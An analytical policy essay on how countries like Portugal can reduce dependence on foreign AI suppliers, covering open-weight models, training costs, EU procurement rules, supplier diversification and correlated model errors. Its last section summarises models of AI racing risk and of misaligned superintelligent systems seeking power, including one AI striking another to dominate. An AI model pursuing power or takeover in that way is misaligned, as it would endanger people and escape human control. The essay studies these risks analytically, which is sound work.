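Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing model weights, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest it might do so if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Companies can also withhold weights on their own. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, although Alibaba publishes the weights of other Qwen models. If releases stopped, existing copies would keep working, but a country that was four months behind the frontier and had no new source would be about sixteen months behind a year later.

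Washington could also make Chinese models harder to use. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes alarm in Washington at Kimi K3's release, and within days there were reports that the government was considering restrictions on Chinese open models. A group representing 179 founders and companies objected on July 22. It wanted stricter rules for models that a foreign adversary operates remotely, but not for published weights that an American company runs itself. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others defended open weights two days later, while OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

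An American restriction would probably affect a hospital that rented servers from Microsoft much more than one with its own. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and own enough hardware to run them, because a download site or a cloud service can close as easily as an API.

That hardware is likely to be American too. The server listed as compatible with Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* uses Nvidia's B300 chips. Chips already bought would keep working after a cutoff, but the US government could block further sales when they wear out or the next model needs more.

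### The dispute over distillation

The gap could also widen if Chinese developers lost access to American models. American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have accused Chinese companies of distillation, or training their own models on the answers of American ones. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors in their terms.

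Outsiders don't know how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. If most of it does and American companies learn to block the technique, Chinese open models will fall further behind, leaving governments that relied on them with a weaker fallback than they planned for. Blocking distillation will matter much less if most of the progress comes from the developers' own research. The lag figures so far can't settle this, because they cover different skills and too short a period.

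### What frontier training costs

A country could avoid relying on anyone's published weights by training its own model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If Portugal spent $300 million on a competitive model in 2026 and that trend continued, it would need about $1 billion in 2027 and $3.7 billion in 2028 to stay competitive. Growth may be slowing as power and capital run short, but even at the slower rate since 2016, 2.4 times a year, Portugal would need $1.7 billion in 2028.

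Money spent on chips may matter less than those figures imply. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training models, has been the main source of recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, though a few, perhaps including the most capable, may have used more.

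An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If it averages 40% of that in training, 10^26 operations take

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, and one of them could finish the job in a month. Europe can therefore afford the final run. It would find it harder to know what to run, and to pay for all the experiments and failed attempts that come first.

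Better training methods help countries that are content to stay behind the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of matching a given model falls by a factor of about six each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60, using only the most efficient model to reach each level of ability. A $300 million model would then cost $50 million to match a year later on Epoch AI's estimate, and $5 million to $19 million on MIRI's. Some of those efficient models may owe part of their success to distillation from other models, so a country working alone should expect to pay more.

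Kaplan's statement is much less encouraging for a country that wants to lead. Portugal can buy chips but not Anthropic's unpublished methods. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the companies with the most chips are still better placed to find the next improvement.

The statement also implies that Washington can do less to hold others back by controlling chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it bad news for proposed treaties that would contain AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If a capable model needs fewer chips, more countries and companies can train one without anyone noticing.

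### What national projects have bought

Switzerland has tested the modest version of national training. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at six times the parameters times the tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24.

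At the illustrative price used earlier, that is about $9 million of chip time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than five months later, used a similar amount of computation, 5.8 × 10^24 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. It came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index, while Apertus was closer to Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024. The comparison is a little unfair to the Swiss, who excluded websites that had opted out of AI training and published their data and methods so that anyone could check them. But it suggests that Switzerland lacked know-how, or willingness to use the same data, more than it lacked chips.

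Britain has spent much more, mostly on computing power. Its government committed £2 billion to expanding public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS within a year. The main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A group of British companies has been building a national open-weight model on Isambard-AI, with release planned for late 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Britain doesn't claim in its official documents to be trying to match the frontier.

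The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has produced the Falcon family of open models and secured an agreement for a five-gigawatt data centre campus. The chips are still American, and to get them the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. According to Chatham House, a country that sides with one AI superpower gets advanced technology quickly but has little room for manoeuvre if that superpower's priorities change.

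Pooling money is of limited help if the pool is small. OpenEuroLLM, a project of about twenty European universities, companies and computing centres, has a budget of €37.4 million for three years. That could pay for useful models in European languages, but it falls well short of the cost of one frontier model. The gigafactories are a more serious attempt, though they will run on imported processors, and European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. By comparison, Elon Musk's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000 chips at one site.

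### Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act

Europe is also trying to create customers for its own suppliers. On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. It would sort cloud and AI services into four assurance levels and link each level to the public-sector work a service could do, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. The European Parliament and national governments must agree on a final text before the act can become law.

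The requirements below come from Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. The description of American companies' position comes from Mondaq and Agence Europe.

| Level | What the service must have | Could an American company qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries | Yes, at least for the largest cloud companies |
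| 3 | EU ownership, control and staffing | Only if the Commission accepts its home country and it meets further conditions |
| 4 | A transparent supply chain under full control, with no foreign interference | Very unlikely |

Each government would decide which level its services need. If Portugal put discharge letters at level 2, the hospital could keep using Microsoft, but at level 3 it might have to switch providers. Mondaq expects most public demand to fall in the two lower levels, so the act may change much less than the word "sovereignty" suggests. Public buyers could also give a bidder up to 15 of 120 points for "Union added value", so an American company that scored 16 points higher on everything else would still win.

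The Commission also wants to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Euronews (2026). That means growth of 17% to 25% a year. Europe's share of global capacity could still fall if other regions build faster.

Chavez objects here, as he does to European ownership, that the chips, software, models and updates may still be American. He fears that Europe will spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return.

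How serious that is depends on the part. If a European cloud company passed the doctor's notes to an OpenAI model, an American order could stop the service the same evening, whoever owned the servers. If the company instead ran a downloaded model on Nvidia chips it had already bought, the service would continue, and the company would have months or years to find replacements. Losing software updates would fall between these cases, since the service would still run but become less secure over time. Level 4 would be most useful if it distinguished between these cases. If it required every part to be European, no advanced AI service could pass.

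### Carnegie's four scenarios

Governments have to choose among these options without knowing how AI will develop. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, bases the choice on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives.

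Fast progress with a large gap produces "Chokepoint World". One or a few companies build systems that nobody else can copy, developers block distillation, and Washington restricts access to the best models. Winter-Levy advises some countries in that world to hold a position in the supply chain that the United States needs. The other scenarios are "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage". The placement of these three below is inferred from their names, and the strategies beside them are inferred from the two variables.

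| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | **Transform or Die:** adopt new models quickly, and adapt jobs and defences before rivals do | **Chokepoint World:** control something the United States needs |
| Slow progress | **Adopt for Advantage:** buy on price, and concentrate on using AI well | **Tiered Access:** negotiate for a high tier, and keep a local fallback |

The scenario that best describes late 2026 depends on the user. Progress is fast, and open models trail by only about four months in general ability, so most hospitals and companies are closer to Transform or Die. National cyber defenders are closer to Chokepoint World, because open models trail further in cyber defense and the June order cut off their access to the very models they wanted.

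Training a national frontier model looks like a poor bet in all four boxes, because a country can download something nearly as good for free when the gap is small and probably can't afford to catch up when it is large. The best argument for keeping some ability to train models is that China might stop publishing weights. A country that could build last year's model would then have a fallback.

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, describes a possibility that can be overlooked when using Carnegie's two variables. In his "Brent Crude AI" scenario, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only enormous companies can afford to produce them. Portugal could then switch suppliers easily but would have no hope of becoming a supplier itself.

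### Leverage in the supply chain

Winter-Levy considers supply-chain leverage valuable in almost every scenario, especially those in which AI poses the greatest threat to middle powers. Taiwan's position in the chip industry goes back to investments in the early 1980s, so a country that starts now may need decades to build comparable leverage.

Forethought suggests three ways to secure access that may be faster: hosting data centres for frontier companies in exchange for guaranteed access, using AI so widely that cutting the country off would cost those companies a lot of money, and buying shares in the companies. Each gives the companies a reason to lobby Washington on the country's behalf, but none binds the US government, which overrode Anthropic's commercial interests with an order in June. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions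 in fifteen partner countries, and the order cut them off along with everyone else.

Wide adoption also means that a cutoff would do more harm to the customer as well as the supplier. Hosting data centres looks like a better option. In 2025 Microsoft announced plans to invest $10 billion in AI data centres in Sines, on the Portuguese coast. Portugal could ask for guaranteed computing time there, or for the right to buy the hardware if Microsoft had to withdraw. It would have to ask before the chips arrived, while Microsoft still needed land, power and permits.

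## Whether buying from several suppliers makes a country safer

Guaranteed computing time in Sines would still leave Portugal relying on Microsoft. The more common advice is to diversify by using suppliers from several countries, so that no single one is indispensable. This can protect a country well against cutoffs, but it can make monitoring more likely, because more companies can then read the country's data.

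### Three suppliers instead of one

Suppose the Lisbon hospital pays three AI suppliers, each able to do all the work the hospital needs. Each holds a full copy of the hospital's records so that it can take over immediately. In a given year, each supplier has a 10% chance of cutting the hospital off and a 10% chance of reading the records for a foreign government. These figures are invented, and we assume for now that the suppliers act independently.

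The hospital loses its service completely only if all three suppliers cut it off:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Its records stay private only if all three leave them alone, so the chance that someone reads them is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.271, or 27.1%.

With one supplier, the risks of a total cutoff and of spying were both 10%. Adding two more suppliers makes a total cutoff a hundred times less likely but spying nearly three times as likely.

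Now suppose that all three suppliers depend on the same source of chips, which has a 5% chance of failing and stopping them all. The chance of losing everything rises to

1 − 0.95 × 0.999 = 0.051, or 5.1%.

Even with ten suppliers, it would stay at about 5%. In practice, a chip shortage would take months or years to stop a service, but a shared cloud company or a single government order could stop one in an evening.

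### Dividing the work

The hospital could instead give each supplier a third of its patients. It would lose some of its service in 27.1% of years, but all of it in only 0.1%. On average it would lose 10% of its service, the same as with one supplier. The same figures apply to spying. The chance that at least one supplier spies is higher, but each supplier can read only a third of the records.

The hospital could instead use one supplier and keep two on standby. It would store its own records and send them to the second supplier only if the first cut it off.

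| Arrangement | All service lost | Average share of service lost | Someone reads records | Average share of records read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Three, each with all the records | 0.1% | 0.1% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Three, each with a third | 0.1% | 10% | 27.1% | 10% |
| One in use, two on standby | 0.1% | 0.1% | 11% | 11% |

*These figures leave out the shared chip source.*

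Dividing the work among suppliers suits discharge letters, because each letter concerns one patient, but it works poorly for a foreign ministry, since a third of its messages might reveal its position in a negotiation. Keeping a backup supplier on standby works best overall, provided the backup works when the hospital needs it. Encryption can reduce the chance of spying in every row of the table.

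The backup could also be an open-weight model run on the hospital's own machines. Even a Chinese model would then protect the hospital from an American cutoff without giving Beijing access to the hospital's data.

### Suppliers that answer to one government

Real suppliers are rarely independent. If two suppliers each have a chance p of cutting the hospital off, the chance that both do so is

p² + r × p × (1 − p),

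where r is the correlation between their decisions. It is 0 if the decisions are unrelated and 1 if the suppliers always act together. With p at 10%, the chance of losing both is 1% when r is 0, 5.5% when r is 0.5 and 10% when r is 1. In the last case the second supplier adds no protection.

Suppliers in the same country can come close to that last case. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that, besides Anthropic, other leading American developers have accepted the government's right to approve who can use their most advanced systems. A hospital that bought from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have three suppliers, but one government could order all three to stop serving it.

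Buying from more suppliers under the same government adds little to the risk of monitoring. Washington could already order the first company to hand over the hospital's records, so it would learn little more from two other American companies. A hosted Chinese service would protect the hospital against an American cutoff order, but it would also give a second government a way to read the records. With hosted services, choosing suppliers under different governments therefore tends to help most against cutoffs and harm privacy most.

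### The argument over software monoculture

Computer security experts have argued about a similar problem for more than twenty years. They call it monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

The best-known warning was *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), written when Microsoft Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers. It distinguished having spare computers from having different kinds of computer. A spare helps if a disk fails at random, but not against an attack that works on every computer with the same flaw. The paper proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry. Its publisher, a trade association, had pressed regulators to act against Microsoft, but said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

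Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, answered Geer in a 2004 debate. According to Princeton CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, he said that splitting the market between two systems would cost a lot and achieve little, because attackers would learn to break into both. He also pointed out that the Slammer worm had caused great disruption while infecting less than 0.2% of the machines on the internet. A reader of the debate report added that if three systems each had a third of the market, and a serious flaw in any of them could bring down the internet, attackers would have three chances to find one.

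In the reader's example, as in the 27.1% calculation, one failure is enough to harm everyone, so variety makes the country less safe. Geer's argument works better for attacks that wipe the disks of infected computers, since users of other systems would keep their files and the country could carry on with whatever survived.

Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later expressed doubts in Schneier on Security's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He argued that one system run by experts is far safer than two run by people who know each less well. He also thought that "two is little better than one", because the diversity that protects living things comes from hundreds of varieties or more. Bradner (2004) had calculated that an organisation using ten unrelated operating systems would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but thought it nearly impossible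 to find more than three such systems. There are more than three AI developers, but few have a frontier model.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, preferred a cheaper kind of variety, in which everyone uses the same software but each copy automatically differs in its internal details. An attack written for one copy might then fail on the next. This could help against hackers but not against a cutoff, because every copy still comes from the same company.

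### The CrowdStrike failure

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the fault crashed entire computers. The update was live for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. It affected over 8.5 million machines, according to Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage*. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off the air, flights stopped and hospitals cancelled appointments.

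Many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. By July 29, the number of Windows computers online with Falcon had returned to about 99% of its pre-update level, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

Microsoft estimated that the update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the damage was great because airlines, banks and hospitals had all chosen the same product. A hospital with three AI suppliers would still have lost access to all of them if its doctors' computers ran Falcon. To benefit from diversification, a country therefore has to look beyond its list of AI suppliers for shared parts such as security software, login services and network equipment.

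Computers running macOS or Linux kept working, which supports Geer's argument. But even without a competitor, CrowdStrike could have avoided most of the harm by sending the update to a few machines first and waiting before sending it to the rest. It adopted staged releases afterwards. AI developers can also release new versions of a model in stages, and a government could require this in a contract for much less than a second supplier would cost.

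### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The hospital might also want a second model to check the first one's letters for errors. That works only if the two models make different mistakes. Researchers have tested this in several ways:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions.
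- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models how pairs of sentences were logically related and checked their answers against the majority view of 100 people.
- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers.
- Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of a missile-defence program and ran each on a million inputs. They were repeating a 1986 experiment in which programs by different people had often failed together.

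| Study | Shared failures counted | Found | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Matching answers when two models were both wrong | 60% | 33%, if models chose wrong answers at random |
| Kohli | Items that all nine models got wrong | 51 of 1,000 | Fewer than 1, if errors were independent |
| Chen | Problems that all 67 models got wrong | 5.2% | About 2%, judging from the overlap between pairs of models |
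| Ron and colleagues | Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 429 | 115, if failures were independent |

Some of this overlap is unsurprising. A multiple-choice question often has one especially tempting wrong answer, so the 33% in the first row is a low baseline. Kohli tested his models on sentences that people also often disagree about, although he found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the problem.

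Kohli also estimated how many independent opinions a group of models is worth. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent models (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

The nine models came from American, Chinese and French companies, so buying from several countries would not have made their mistakes independent. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a model from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Models from different companies probably make similar errors because developers train on much of the same internet text and some train on other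 models' answers. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. But more accurate models also make fewer errors in total, so it is not clear that the overall danger is growing.

Reducing the overlap can also help less than it seems to. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) inferred how 15 open-weight models judged the same claims from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of inferring the judgements. The formula for two suppliers explains this, because two models that are each often wrong will sometimes both be wrong by chance. A more accurate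 checker may therefore help more than a foreign one.

Other results are more encouraging. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviews by two different models shared 37% to 46% of their findings, while repeated reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62%. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the results by majority vote. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, while groups from a single model achieved less than 30%.

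Voting by three programs also cut the average number of failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. Buying from several suppliers may therefore protect a hospital much better against one system that fails badly because of a faulty update or tampering than against mistakes that all the systems tend to make.

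The suppliers should also be of similar quality. When Chen had groups of three models vote on a hard set of questions, the groups scored ten percentage points lower on average than their best member, because the weaker models outvoted it. A hospital with one excellent model and two mediocre ones would do better to have a person review the cases where the models disagree.

All these experiments concern unintentional errors. A political slant that Beijing requires should be easier to catch by comparison with an American model, since its developer has no reason to copy the slant.

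### When everyone uses the same model

Sharing a model can also cause harm even when the model works normally. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes two hypothetical firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm. Each firm can do better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two may hire worse employees overall than if both had made their own rankings.

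This happens because the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same list. If the algorithm has overrated that candidate, nobody reassesses them. A separate ranking might have put someone better first.

Kim and colleagues simulated something similar with real CVs. Each employer picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If each employer had instead chosen its quarter of applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the applicants without interviews were probably unsuited to the job, in which case the models' agreement was correct.

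The loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on it in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there. This matters little for discharge letters, because hospitals don't compete for them, but it would matter if Portugal used one model to screen every application for a public job.

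### The dispute over Huawei

Governments have already had to decide, when building 5G mobile networks, whether buying from a supplier they distrust can make them safer. Only a few companies make the radio equipment for these networks, chiefly Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Huawei of China. The United States urged its allies to exclude Huawei because it feared that the Chinese government could use the equipment for spying or sabotage.

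Britain first tried to mix suppliers. In July 2019 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee argued that relying on only two companies would make networks less resilient and reduce competition, so adding a third could improve security overall even if Britain trusted it less. Trusted suppliers could also fail, as in December 2018, when an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people in Britain for most of a day. In January 2020 the government kept Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the network and limited it to 35% of the rest.

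Australia had already rejected that approach in 2018. Mike Burgess, who led its signals intelligence agency, argued that 5G blurs the line between the core of a network and its edge, so a threat anywhere in the network threatens all of it. On that view, even a small share of Huawei equipment would create a new way into the network.

The extra supplier, Huawei, was also hard to check. Britain had a special centre for inspecting its products, but in 2019 the board overseeing the centre said it could give only limited assurance about them. The board blamed poor engineering, not Chinese interference.

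Britain eventually excluded Huawei from its 5G networks because of its suppliers' shared dependence on chips. In May 2020 Washington restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and British experts concluded that they could no longer vouch for whatever Huawei used instead. In July the British government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove all of it from their networks by the end of 2027. It expected the change to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. An American rule was enough to remove a Chinese supplier that had seemed to protect Britain against trouble with the others.

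Burgess's objection applies strongly to hosted Chinese AI services, which handle live data and need constant contact with their maker. It is much weaker for a downloaded model because a hospital can run one on machines with no outside connection, which is impossible for a mobile network.

### What a second supplier costs

Removing a supplier tends to cost more than governments expect. The US Congress set aside $1.9 billion for small mobile operators to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, and later had to add about $3 billion.

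Switching AI models is cheaper than replacing network equipment because it requires no work on masts. A hospital that wanted a backup model would still have to rewrite its instructions for that model, connect it to the records system, test it on old cases and train the doctors. It would have to repeat the tests whenever either supplier changed its model. If it skipped them to save money, it might not discover that the backup confuses two drugs until it had lost access to its main model.

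Each system also needs people to protect it. Suppose a security team can hold the yearly chance of a break-in to 10% when it looks after one system. If the same team has to look after three, the chance might rise to 15% for each. The chance of at least one break-in would then be

1 − 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.386, or 38.6%.

That is worse than the 27.1% in the original calculation, and a small clinic with one part-time technician could do worse still.

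A standby supplier that can take over at once saves roughly this much a year:

(p − J) × H × T.

Here p is the yearly chance that the main supplier cuts the service, J is the chance that both suppliers do, H is the harm per month, and T is the number of months an unprepared customer would need to find a replacement. The hospital should buy the standby only if the saving is larger than the standby's cost plus the expected harm from any extra spying or break-ins.

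In the earlier example, the harm to Portugal's hospitals was €10 million a month. With p at 10% and J at 1%, a standby would be worth about €450,000 a year if the hospitals could otherwise find another hosted model in two weeks, and €16.2 million a year if they would need eighteen months to build a replacement. If both suppliers answered to the same government and J was 8%, the €16.2 million would fall to €3.6 million.

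Discharge letters are a poor reason for Portugal to pay for three suppliers, since the hospitals could switch quickly after a cutoff. Using several suppliers makes more sense for systems that take a long time to replace and do serious harm when they stop, such as software that schedules operations across the country. Even there, buying one well-tested backup from outside the main supplier's jurisdiction is probably better than adding several suppliers inside it. Hospitals can test the backup cheaply by switching to it for a day twice a year.

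## Whether several AI powers make the world safer than one

A backup AI supplier under a different government can protect Portugal's hospitals. But if many countries pay to develop alternatives, more organisations may end up building frontier AI, and a serious accident at any of them could harm people everywhere. Portugal could be right to want another supplier even if the world would be safer with fewer frontier developers.

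People disagree partly because they fear different disasters. Those who worry most about losing control of AI, or about terrorists using it to kill millions, tend to want fewer developers, while those who worry more about one government or company ruling everyone else tend to want several.

### Racing and precautions

The standard argument for fewer developers is that competitors cut corners on safety to get ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, turned it into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses how careful to be, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of

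c − s

wins the race. The winner's AI then works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose a team with a capability of 0.9 takes every precaution and scores −0.1. A weaker rival with a capability of 0.6 takes half the precautions, scores 0.1 and wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk, so the world faces a 50% chance of disaster.

Two other numbers determine how careful the teams choose to be. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each does best by choosing

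s = μ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five choose 0.2. Going from two teams to five therefore raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

The effect of extra teams changes with what the teams know. The table applies the paper's formulas with enmity at 0.5.

| What each team knows | Skill matters little: two teams | Skill matters little: five teams | Skill matters a lot: two teams | Skill matters a lot: five teams |
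|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

*Chance of disaster. μ is 1 where skill matters little and 5 where it matters a lot.*

More teams make the world safer only when each team knows just its own strength (the middle row) and skill matters a lot. Weak teams then take risks, but a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The bottom row, where teams also know each other's strength, is probably the most realistic, because AI companies publish test results and outsiders compare their models. Companies can hide their unreleased models, though.

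The model is good evidence that rivalry can make an accident more likely, but it can't be used to judge whether one AI power would be safer overall. It assumes that complete safety is possible, so in the model a developer without rivals never causes a disaster. It also counts a winner's success as a good result even if the winner then uses its AI to rule everyone else.

### How rivalry affects speed

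Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how much faster AI labs would go if they competed. In his model, three labs in one country advance AI from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes into making AI more capable, it takes 69 months, with a 6% chance. The chance of catastrophe would be 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four or five.

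These results describe a hypothetical scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose other inputs to fit them. The reason racing and a common rule lead to different results is more useful than the exact percentages.

In Gan's model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

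N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures the cost of waiting. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, the three labs each require a reduction of

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%.

If a common rule made every lab wait, a safety gain of only 0.25% would justify a month's delay, because no lab would lose ground. A lab that is racing needs a gain 33 times as large to justify the same delay.

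With one lab, the formula also gives 0.25%. A monopoly and three labs under a common rule would be equally cautious, so reducing the number of labs isn't the only way to slow a race. The result depends partly on Gan's assumption that, at a given pace, three labs together create no more danger than one. When he instead gives each lab its own fixed amount of danger, total risk rises with each additional lab, up to five.

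Slowing down would also give researchers more time to use existing AI to make the next generation safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a race shortens the time at each level of capability, so less AI labour goes into safety research before the danger increases.

Even a catastrophic danger may not be enough to stop a race, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. If a catastrophe would hurt every country equally, whoever caused it, then a government that expects its rival to go ahead faces the danger whether or not it stops. The danger no longer affects its choice, but the prize for winning still does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a risk of losing control of 10% or more because they consider falling behind unacceptable. The argument for going ahead fails if one side's restraint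 would lead the other to hold back too.

### One good system or one bad one

Extra projects could add danger even if nobody hurried, because each is another chance to build a system that goes wrong. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine this as part of what they call the polarity problem, the question of how likely one superintelligent AI is to dominate all others. They suppose that each such system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's.

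With one system, humanity has a 10% chance of getting a good one. With five independent systems, the chance of at least one good system is

1 − 0.9^5 = 41%,

and the chance of at least one bad system is

1 − 0.1^5 = 99.999%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several systems. They argue that in a large population of AI systems, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and that people could still have influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. They accept that long wars between AI systems could kill many human bystanders, and that a high enough risk of such wars would reverse their conclusion.

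How many good systems it takes to protect people matters enormously. The table compares one system with five.

| Chance that each system is good | One system | Five, if one good system is enough | Five, if three must be good | Five, if all must be good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 60% | 60% | 99% | 68% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | 99% | 59% |

*Chance that people stay safe, if the systems turn out good or bad independently.*

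If defence is much easier than attack, one good system may be enough, so five systems are safer than one however likely each is to be good. If attack is much easier, a single bad system can do irreparable harm, so one system is always safer than five. If the two are roughly balanced and a majority of systems must be good, five are safer than one only when each is more likely to be good than bad.

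The balance between offense and defense probably depends on the type of attack. In computer security, a defender with a good AI model can find a flaw before an attacker does, and one correction can protect millions of machines. Defense looks harder in biology, because the first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and an engineered virus could spread around the world in much less time.

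These calculations also assume that the systems fail independently, but different companies' models already share many errors. If all five systems always failed together or not at all, five would be no safer or riskier than one.

### Whether several powers would remain

A world that starts with several AI powers might not keep them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model two AI systems that pursue power for themselves. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The first ends up alone if

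attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how much later the second system began. Suppose an attack takes 60 days to prepare and a defence takes 30. If the second system is 180 days behind, it needs 210 days to be ready, so the first can strike 150 days earlier. If it is only 20 days behind, it is ready after 50 days and survives.

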